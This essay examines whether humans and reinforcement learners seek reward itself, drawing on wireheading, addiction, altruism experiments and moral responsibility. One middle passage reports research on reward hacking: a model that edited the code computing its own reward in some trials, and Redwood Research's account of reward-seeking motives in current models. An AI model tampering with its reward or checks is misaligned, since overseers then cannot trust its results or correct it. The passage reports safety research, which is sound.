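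Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it and need not become a goal. In one example, someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the taste produces reward. Thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" then become more likely in similar situations. A wish for reward grows stronger only if the person was already thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Similarly, a robot rewarded for putting rubbish away in a blue room has no more reason to start wanting reward than to start wanting blue walls.

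Turner argues that the woman at the party has no particular drive to take cocaine, because thinking about taking it has never led to reward. Past reward has strengthened other things, such as looking after her daughter. If she tries the drug, the reward will strengthen whatever led her to accept. That might be trust in her friend or the thought that drugs feel good. In the second case, she will become more of a reward seeker.

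Computer scientists have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour that brings the most reward, provided they explore thoroughly. Turner points out that people would eventually cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding supply of cocaine if these proofs applied to them. But a person can't explore that thoroughly, because trying every possible action would soon kill them. People can also foresee what a drug would do to them. Similarly, someone who cares about dogs may avoid wireheading because they foresee that it would make them stop caring about dogs.

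Turner accepts that some people want reward for its own sake and that many others want it a little. Most people would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the argument to algorithms that adjust behaviour directly and have no model of the world. People have such models, so the argument does not cover much of what they do.

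In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes (2021) describes the brain as a planner with desires and a simple process that edits those desires whenever reward differs from what the planner expected. The planner cannot query the reward system to find out how much reward an untried plan would produce, so it has to judge the plan by its current desires.

Suppose, using invented scores, that the woman gives 2 to feeling high, which she has never experienced, and −100 to becoming dependent and neglecting her daughter. If her risk of dependence is 17%, the rate among cocaine users in the American survey, the plan scores 2 − 0.17 × 100 = −15, and she declines. If she took the drug anyway and it felt far better than she expected, the editing process might raise the score for feeling high to 20. The same plan would then score 3 and she would accept next time, so foresight protects her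 best before she first takes the drug.

Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, which is wanting more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, which is wanting nothing else. Almost nobody has the strong drive. One explanation resembles blocking. Children learn early that sweets predict a certain reward. When they later learn that signals in their brains predict the same reward, no prediction error is left to make them want the signals. This protection would fail for a drug that always produces a prediction error, as cocaine does in Redish's model.

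Seth Herd, who also works on AI safety, replies that people do optimise for reward, but badly. If so, the woman's desires are rough estimates of future reward. She may underestimate how good cocaine feels and still be right to refuse it. Suppose the high would bring a reward of 10, and she would have a 17% chance of becoming dependent, which would bring a reward of −100. The expected total is 10 − 17 = −7. If she is impatient and counts dependence as only −30, she gets 10 − 5.1 = 4.9 and takes the drug, still trying to get reward but doing it badly.

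Byrnes and Herd therefore agree that she might refuse ordinary cocaine. Their accounts would differ over a hypothetical drug that carried no risk of dependence and raised her total reward by 50, but made her stop loving her daughter, whom other people would look after well. In this example, she gives a score of −80 to no longer loving her daughter.

| Offer | Total reward | Score by her present desires |
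|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cocaine | 10 − 17 = −7 | 2 − 17 = −15 |
| Safe drug that ends her love for her daughter | 50 | 2 − 80 = −78 |

Learning that the true figure is 50 should change her mind if her desires are only estimates of reward, but not if she wants to love her daughter for its own sake, because she never doubted that she would be happy. Byrnes similarly argues that someone who likes chocolate ice cream may not mind coming to prefer strawberry, but would mind very much if their brain gradually made them stop loving their children.

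Herd could answer that the woman refuses because she cannot really believe the figure or cannot imagine the happiness, and that may be true of some people. But if every refusal can count as a mistake in estimating reward, the account predicts nothing unless it specifies in advance which mistakes people make and what information would correct them.

Experiments have since provided some evidence on whether AI systems seek reward. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks in which it could cheat, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It changed the code to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, whereas a model without this training never did. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) reports signs of motives like reward-seeking in some current models, but argues that training could also produce a system that wants each single action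 reinforced, or one that wants developers to keep using it, even if that means less reward. These systems could behave identically during training. Redwood Research suggests giving a model real control over its own training in an isolated setting, to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. Cheating on a task is weaker evidence of reward-seeking, because a model can learn to cheat without caring about reward.

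### Refusals that a reward maximiser would also make

An agent that maximises its total reward over the long term would refuse cocaine if it expected the later losses to exceed the pleasure. The many people who never try drugs are therefore weak evidence against the claim that people aim at reward, unless they would also refuse a drug they knew to be safe.

A perfect reward maximiser would take a medicine to get rid of an unpleasant craving, but it would not need naltrexone to limit its drinking, because it could drink the right amount without help. A patient who takes naltrexone in the morning because they expect to drink too much in the evening has conflicting preferences, as Ainslie describes. They might still be seeking the most reward over their lifetime but struggling to control themselves. Such patients show that people are not perfect maximisers, which Herd accepts, but not that people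 seek something other than reward.

Hunger strikes are harder to reconcile with the claim that people aim at reward. A reward maximiser might go hungry for weeks to get years of better prison conditions, but it would have to eat in time to enjoy them. It would starve to death only if it expected the rest of its life to contain more punishment than reward. A prisoner might expect that if abandoning his comrades would cause him unbearable shame, but to use this explanation we would need evidence of the shame other than his refusal to eat.

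A maximiser that believed Nozick's description of the experience machine would connect immediately. Some defenders of psychological hedonism reply that people refuse because the thought of connecting is unpleasant, but an agent with long foresight would put up with a moment's distress for a lifetime of pleasure. Refusing the machine therefore conflicts most directly with the aim claim, but people have only refused it in answer to questionnaires. The hunger strikers are better evidence because they gave up their lives, though very few people have done the same.

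## What in a person corresponds to the reward function

If people are reinforcement learners, something in them must play the part of the reward function, and it has to account for both a baby and the hunger strikers who died in the Maze prison for the status of political prisoners. De Font-Reaulx calls this the puzzle of reward. Learning starts from reward, so reward has to be simple enough for a newborn's brain to produce. In the standard theory, reward is also what the agent is trying to get, so in people it ought to be something they care about for its own sake. Few adults live for sweetness, which is simple enough to teach a baby, and newborns can't detect the justice that some adults live for.

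Engineers don't face this question because they write the reward function themselves. Juechems and Summerfield (2019) point out in *Where does value come from?* that nobody awards people points for what they do. People receive only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and their brains have to turn these into reward. Haas (2023) assumes in *The Evaluative Mind* that brains do this but takes no position on how.

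### Innate signals

According to *nativism*, reward consists of the signals that primary reinforcers innately produce, so a twenty-dollar bill is valuable only because it leads to such signals. De Font-Reaulx thinks much of neuroscience takes nativism for granted.

Steven Byrnes describes people as planners with desires that reward gradually changes. In his theory of where the innate reward signals come from, explained in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the brain has two subsystems. The *learning subsystem* includes the neocortex and the striatum and can do little that is useful at birth. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, was largely hardwired by natural selection and produces the reward signals. It also has simple senses of its own, which can pick out faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing a scene.

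A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires feels ashamed, yet no gene can specify what an admired colleague is. To explain such reactions, Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering subsystem will do next from the concepts active in the learning subsystem. Babies laugh when someone tickles them, perhaps because the steering subsystem detects slight danger in an otherwise safe situation. A circuit that learns to predict this laughter may later respond to a joke or an awkward silence. Its prediction goes back to the steering subsystem, which can then trigger laughter at something it could not detect by itself.

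Songbirds provide some support for Byrnes's theory, though the Thought Assessors remain a hypothesis. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises, and its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the remembered one. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. An innate mechanism can therefore reward an animal for matching something it has learned. Byrnes's theory would also explain why a 2023 study found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. But these regions also control breathing, sleep and temperature, which may require many cell types anyway.

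The theory allows thoughts alone to produce reward. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that if only the sight of a large spider were unpleasant, people could solve the problem by closing their eyes. He also imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy his spouse a small bubble tea if he lets it vaporise a distant planet full of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know, because thinking about the aliens' fate would be as unpleasant as stubbing a toe. Byrnes suggests that the circuit behind such compassion learns only when other people are physically present. If it kept learning in their absence, each unpunished betrayal would teach a person that absent friends do not matter.

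De Font-Reaulx has two objections to nativism. First, if people ultimately seek innate signals, they do science and love their children only as a means of triggering those signals. Second, nativism implies that the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces the signals, but most people regard such behaviour as a disorder and can resist it when they reflect.

Both objections depend on people aiming for the same signal that teaches them, which Byrnes does not assume. In a discussion below his post, he defines the reward function as whatever occupies a particular place in a learning algorithm, and treats the aims of the trained agent as a separate question. The prisoners' innate rewards could have taught them loyalty without making loyalty a means to further reward. This answers the objections but leaves open what adults aim for, because we can no longer infer their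 aims from innate signals.

A theory that counts imagined approval as reward may also explain too much. Byrnes guesses that a typical person might imagine other people's approval 10,000 times a day and get a little reward each time. A prisoner alone in his cell could then get reward from refusing a meal by imagining such approval. Unless someone finds a way to measure these small rewards, a theorist can use them to explain almost any sacrifice.

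### Goals as reward

On the *goal-based view*, reward comes from achieving whatever a person wants for its own sake, including things they learned to want. The best evidence for this view is the experiments in which people learned from meaningless patterns they had just been told to aim for.

Juechems and Summerfield build their version on the theory that food is rewarding when it brings the body closer to its set points. They suggest that people also form set points for such things as professional status, financial security and moral worth. Reward is then the progress a person has made since the last step:

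reward = previous distance from all set points − present distance from them

Suppose a woman wants 10 units each of career success and friendship, and has 4 and 8. If her distance from these goals is measured in a straight line, as on a map, it is √(6² + 2²) = 6.32. Two more units of career success would reduce it to 4.47, for a reward of 1.85, while two more units of friendship would reduce it only to 6, for a reward of 0.32. Career success is more rewarding for her at present because she is further from her goal there.

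Large decisions are also easier under this theory. A student who tried to maximise future reward would have to compare an enormous number of possible lives. Juechems and Summerfield think it is more realistic that she decides to become a lawyer and then asks what would bring her closer to that goal.

In one of Juechems and Summerfield's experiments, people filled a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money based on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in part of the frontal cortex tracked how much each choice corrected the imbalance, not the total number of animals. This fits the theory, but the payment rule gave people a reason to keep the numbers equal. Juechems and Summerfield also cite a 1997 study in which New York taxi drivers seemed to go home once they had earned a target amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. The economist Henry Farber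 later analyzed records of far more trips and found that drivers mostly worked longer when they could earn more.

The goal-based view easily explains the hunger strikers, who refused food to gain political status. It also explains people who refuse the experience machine because they want to write a great poem, not just feel as if they had. Drugs and electrodes are harder to explain, because few people adopt the goal of becoming dependent, and a rat that pokes its nose into a hole for a burst of dopamine had no such goal before the experimenters stimulated its brain. Juechems and Summerfield accept that people and animals do some things simply because they like them.

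A deeper problem is where goals come from. If people learn which goals to adopt, they need some signal of whether a goal is good. In ordinary reinforcement learning that signal would be reward, but here goals define reward, so the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield admit this. They suggest that people adopt some goals as steps towards simpler needs and take others from friends or advertising, and that the choice is probably partly arbitrary. If every chain of goals ends in an innate need, the view becomes a form of nativism. If some chains end in an arbitrary choice, the theory doesn't explain why far more people want children than want to collect string.

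### Reward as evidence

According to De Font-Reaulx's own solution, *evidentialism*, people learn from reward signals but seek a quantity he calls *basic value*, which their minds can only estimate. Light on the retina is evidence of how far away a tree is, but we perceive the tree's distance, not the light. Similarly, pleasure at a taste is evidence that the food is worth having.

In the formal model, a hidden parameter θ (theta) fixes the basic value of every outcome. The agent never observes θ. It starts with a belief about each possible θ and revises these beliefs after each signal by Bayes' rule:

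new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability of the signal if θ is true

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the beliefs must be rescaled to add up to 1. The agent then chooses by the average value of each option, weighted by how strongly it believes in each possibility.

Suppose an unfamiliar food is either good, with a basic value of 1, or worthless, with a value of 0. Good food tastes pleasant 80% of the time and worthless food 20% of the time.

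| What happens | Belief that the food is good |
|---|---|
| Before tasting it | 0.5 |
| It tastes pleasant | 0.8 |
| It tastes pleasant again | 0.94 |
| The person learns that the second helping contained a sweetener that makes anything taste pleasant | 0.8 |

The last step distinguishes an evidentialist learner from one that aims for the signal, which would not care why the second helping tasted good. The evidentialist learner disregards the good taste once it understands the cause, as people disregard an optical illusion they understand, and for the same reason it has no motive to wirehead.

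De Font-Reaulx also shows that the brain need not calculate with Bayes' rule. The ordinary learning rule, given the signal in place of reward, reaches the right values in simple settings if the signal is correct on average. A food with a basic value of 1 might produce a signal of 0.5 on some days and 1.5 on others, and the errors will cancel out. But if a sweetener with a basic value of 0 always produces a signal of 1, the learner will settle on 1. More experience does not help when the signal is always wrong in the same direction. De Font-Reaulx makes this point about a person whose real good is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. Only another source of information can correct the error, such as the signal from the gut in mice or, for people, a food label.

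Evidentialism explains well why people take naltrexone or disulfiram. A drinker who believes that alcohol feels better than it is has good reason to weaken the misleading signal. Evidentialism can also explain a case from an online discussion, *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*. A reader there imagined a sadist who enjoys hurting people but avoids it because he doesn't accept that it is worth doing.

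Addiction fits De Font-Reaulx's account less well. The woman with the pain electrode knew what caused her sensations, yet spent whole days producing them. People also continue to see an optical illusion after they understand it, but few continue to act on it. De Font-Reaulx would have to add that reflection can only partly correct estimates of value, and say when it fails.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that an agent that doubts its own reward signals should avoid irreversible choices, since it may later discover that it was wrong. That would be a sensible reason not to enter an experience machine for life, but it cannot be the main one, because most of Weijers's students also refused a machine that let them out every two years.

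It is also unclear what would make an estimate of basic value correct. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that drives motivation. He says someone can devote his life to holiness even if nothing is holy. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, he compares the value of an option to its weight, which a rational agent estimates but does not decide. Yet a signal can mislead people about value only if they can be wrong about what is valuable. People who would accept a pill for pleasant feelings may think that pleasure is itself worth having, and the formal model does not show that they are mistaken.

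### How a football team becomes rewarding

Innate reward signals could also be connected to adult concerns if the signals can acquire new causes. In a talk at *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* at UMass Amherst in May 2026, the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada gave the example of a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. As a boy, the fan took innate pleasure in watching athletic feats and in being with his father and friends. Over time he became attached to the team, and now a Lions victory produces reward directly. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada calls the innate part the *attachment basis*. He suggests, as a first approximation, that the brain infers a hidden common cause behind several rewarding things and attaches reward to that cause.

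This resembles secondary reinforcement, but the two accounts differ on what should happen after the fan's father has died and his friends have moved away. If he values the team because it predicts their company, that value should fade over years of watching alone. If he has become attached to the team itself, a victory should delight him as much as ever. Many lifelong fans seem to be attached in this way, although they may also enjoy talking to other fans.

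Attachment accounts well for people who adopt children. Natural selection could have made a baby's face and touch rewarding, and the parents' attachment to the particular child then continues after the child is no longer a baby. Attachment also stops the regress in the goal-based view, because its innate basis determines what people can become attached to. But Sripada's account is only a sketch, and he does not explain why one boy becomes attached to the team and his brother to the stadium's hot dogs.

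Aronowitz doubts that reward, whatever its source, contains everything a person values. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), she describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes that it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy when she plans lunch, and she might eat something else if she asked instead whether she wanted spicy food. In reinforcement learning, someone has to divide the world into states and actions before learning starts, and outside the laboratory people mostly do this for themselves. Aronowitz thinks part of what Masha values survives in how she divides up her options. A hunger striker may likewise stop asking each morning whether to eat, in which case the reward from food hardly affects his decision.

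### Pleasure and altruism

People argued over what they ultimately seek long before reinforcement learning existed. *Psychological hedonism* is the theory that people ultimately seek only their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain. It matches the aim claim if the reward signal is pleasure. De Font-Reaulx considers it empirically implausible that the two are the same, and Berridge's finding that rats worked for rewards without showing more signs of liking them supports this view.

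Hedonists can explain why people help others, because watching someone suffer is unpleasant and helping ends that discomfort. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested this explanation on 44 female students. Each watched what she believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. After two of the ten planned rounds, the experimenter asked the observer whether she would take Elaine's place. Half of the observers had read that Elaine shared their interests and values, which was meant to increase their empathy. Half of each group knew they could leave at once if they refused, while the others would have to watch the remaining rounds.

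| Elaine's interests and values | Agreed to take her place if free to leave | Agreed if they had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Different from the student's | 18% | 64% |
| Similar to the student's | 91% | 82% |

We would expect a student who wanted only to end her own distress to leave when she could. Most of those who had little in common with Elaine did leave. Those who felt close to her helped even though they could have left, which suggests that they cared about what happened to her.

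Hedonists can reply that students who left might have expected to feel guilty or to go on thinking about Elaine. If thoughts alone can produce negative reward, as Byrnes holds, leaving the room would not prevent it. In 1987 Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed another explanation, that empathy makes people sad and they help to cheer themselves up. When participants believed that a pill had temporarily frozen their mood, so that helping could not improve it, empathy no longer made them help more. Batson's group then found that people with high empathy helped just as much when they expected something else to cheer them up soon. In another of the group's experiments, such people also felt better when the victim was spared without their help, so they did not want only the satisfaction of having helped.

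Together these experiments rule out some simple selfish motives, though each involved small groups and a brief, staged emergency. They test people's aims, not how people acquired them. Even if the students cared about Elaine for her own sake, they may have learned to care about others through innate rewards.

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder used this possibility to define desire. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he proposed that wanting something for its own sake means that the thought of having it contributes to the brain's reward-learning signal. On this view, a mother wants her daughter to be well if believing that she is well has this effect. She wants her daughter's health, not the signal, so the theory connects desire to reward without hedonism. However, it implies that a mother who lost the ability to learn from reward would no longer want her daughter to be well, which is hard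 to believe. It also implies that participants who learned from an abstract pattern briefly wanted the pattern for its own sake.

Peter Carruthers, another philosopher, gives pleasure a larger role. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, he argues that people decide by imagining an outcome and reacting to it with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. The outcome attracts them because this feeling becomes part of how they represent it. They need not believe the outcome will bring them pleasure later.

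This would explain how the unpleasant thought of entering the experience machine could outweigh the happiness someone expects from it. In *Human Motives* (2024), Carruthers uses the same idea to build a version of hedonism that avoids the usual objections, though he rejects hedonism himself. He argues that pleasure is a perception-like way of representing something as good, so a person moved by pleasure at the thought of a friend's recovery is responding to the recovery. He concludes that people can be genuinely altruistic.

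Carruthers and de Font-Reaulx agree that such signals can be right or wrong. For Carruthers, they carry information about *adaptive* value, roughly what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. On this view the pleasure of saccharin is a mistake, as one would expect. But joy at an adopted child's recovery might partly be a mistake too, and parents who understood this would probably see no reason to feel it less.

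### One scale of value or many

A reward function produces a single number, so a learner can weigh food against safety or friendship on one scale. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally uses such a scale. They argue that people usually choose without working out what things are worth to them, though they do not deny that people can do so.

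People can choose between an orange and a car without calculating the value of either, because they want the orange when they are thirsty and the car when they have to travel. A common scale of value ought to help most when the options are close. Yet people spend so long choosing between brands of tuna that their time is worth more than the money they could save, which suggests that they are bad at comparing time with money.

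Hayden and Niv also point to a famous gambling problem. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. The chance of winning halves each time the prize doubles, so each possible toss adds 50 cents to the average winnings:

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

The game's expected payoff is infinite, but people will not pay even $10 to play. Since 1738 the standard explanation has been that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. But to fit people's actual bids, the value of each extra dollar would have to fall so steeply that the same scale fails to predict their other choices. Simple rules of thumb fit better. In the *priority heuristic*, for instance, people compare options on one feature, choose if the difference is large enough, and otherwise move on to the next feature.

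If there were a single scale of value, different measures of it should also agree, but often they do not. The rats that preferred saccharin to cocaine when offered both would still press a lever more times for cocaine. Many brain regions become more active when something valuable is on offer, but they may be responding to how much attention it attracts or how vigorously the animal is about to act.

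Finally, some reinforcement-learning methods store no values for actions. *Policy-gradient* methods keep only a probability for each action and raise it when the action turns out well. These probabilities cannot be read as values. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best policy is to play each move a third of the time, whether the prize is one dollar or a thousand.

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) replies that a policy-gradient learner still needs a common scale while it is learning, because it adjusts the probability of each action according to the total reward that followed, and that total has to combine food, safety and everything else. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, also argue that policy-gradient methods are not really free of value.

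Sripada makes a similar point about rules of thumb. Someone who uses the priority heuristic does not work out the overall value of each option, but must still have decided that the heuristic was worth using. People tend to choose rules that suit the problem. A model in which they learn the value of each rule, based on its accuracy and the time it takes, predicted their choices better than simpler models did. In other experiments, people planned more carefully when correct answers earned more, but only if planning made them more accurate. Sripada concludes that even when two systems in the brain produce recommendations that cannot be compared directly, the brain can compare how well each system has done in the past.

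His positive evidence includes brain scans showing that the same regions respond to food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes, and that the strength of the response predicts how people trade one for another. He also asks how else a brain could store the countless trade-offs people make, and revise them all when one food stops being nourishing.

Sripada's defence is strongest for learning, which matters most for the reward function, but a person could have learned from a single scale and still not consult one when choosing. Hayden and Niv accept that adding up rewards of different kinds requires a common unit, but they think a learner might need only comparisons that hold among the options at hand. The biological evidence does not settle whether there is a single scale. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of the brain's learning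 centre, and Byrnes expects people to have hundreds of separate teaching signals, only one of which represents how good a thought is overall.

### Blame for a reward function nobody chose

Sripada's talk was mainly about whether a reinforcement learner can deserve praise, blame or punishment. He starts with a simple agent whose reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. It might choose grapes by accident, or because it does not know where the cheese is. But if it knows the consequences of its actions and makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese. It also cannot learn to prefer grapes, because it judges everything it learns by how much reward results. The reward function sets the standard for success, so the agent cannot learn that the standard is wrong.

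The same reasoning applies if cheese and grapes are replaced with cruelty and kindness. An agent rewarded only for cruelty cannot knowingly and competently choose to be kind, and cannot learn to want to be kind. Sripada concludes that it is not truly responsible for its cruelty, and that the same holds for every agent of this type. He thinks this applies to AI systems built on reinforcement learning, and also to people if they are reinforcement learners, which he regards as an open empirical question.

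Philosophers have long argued that nobody is responsible for anything, either because the distant past and the laws of nature determine what we do, or because we would first have to be responsible for our own desires. Sripada's argument relies on neither premise. The problem he describes also differs from the loss of control in addiction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* discusses. An addicted person may be unable to keep to a sincere decision to stop, whereas the cruel agent does what it sets out to do.

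He considers several arguments that the agent is responsible and rejects them all. A larger and more complicated world would not change the agent's aims. Random choices would make it less predictable but no more responsible. A higher-order reward function might let it choose among ordinary ones, but someone or something must have fixed the higher-order one.

A more promising suggestion is to reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and let it work out what that is. Such an agent could discover that deceiving people is wrong and stop doing it. But an agent rewarded for serving its own interests could follow the same moral reasoning and reach the same conclusion without having any motive to act on it.

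Sripada argues that experience corrects learned values but not the reward function. This is a reply to the suggestion that experience would correct a bad starting point, as it does for beliefs. Two people who begin with different opinions about a coin will agree after enough tosses, provided neither was completely certain. In Sripada's view, those opinions correspond to learned values, while the reward function corresponds to the rule that scores an opinion by its accuracy, which no number of tosses can change.

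An evidentialist learner can discover that its reward signals are misleading and stop trusting them. But the hidden parameter that fixes basic value is still given in advance, so Sripada could repeat his argument about that parameter. Attachment does not do much to answer his argument either. A boy raised in Chicago would have become attached to a different team, but he would have chosen neither his city nor the attachment basis he was born with.

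Many philosophers would deny that agents lack responsibility just because they can't change their aims. On *deep self* theories, people are responsible for actions that express what they most deeply care about, even if they could not have come to care about something else. Sripada himself published a theory of this kind in 2015. By that standard, the cruel agent is clearly responsible, because its cruelty expresses what it most deeply cares about. A defender of his newer argument could answer that calling an agent cruel doesn't imply that it deserves to suffer for its cruelty.

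Sripada's argument also requires every lasting departure from the reward function to be an error. On Byrnes's account, a mother can knowingly refuse a safe drug that would bring her far more reward but end her love for her daughter. Sripada would have to say that she has misjudged the drug's value. If she has not, her reward function does not limit her knowing choices in the way his argument requires, even though she did not choose the rewards that taught her to love her daughter.
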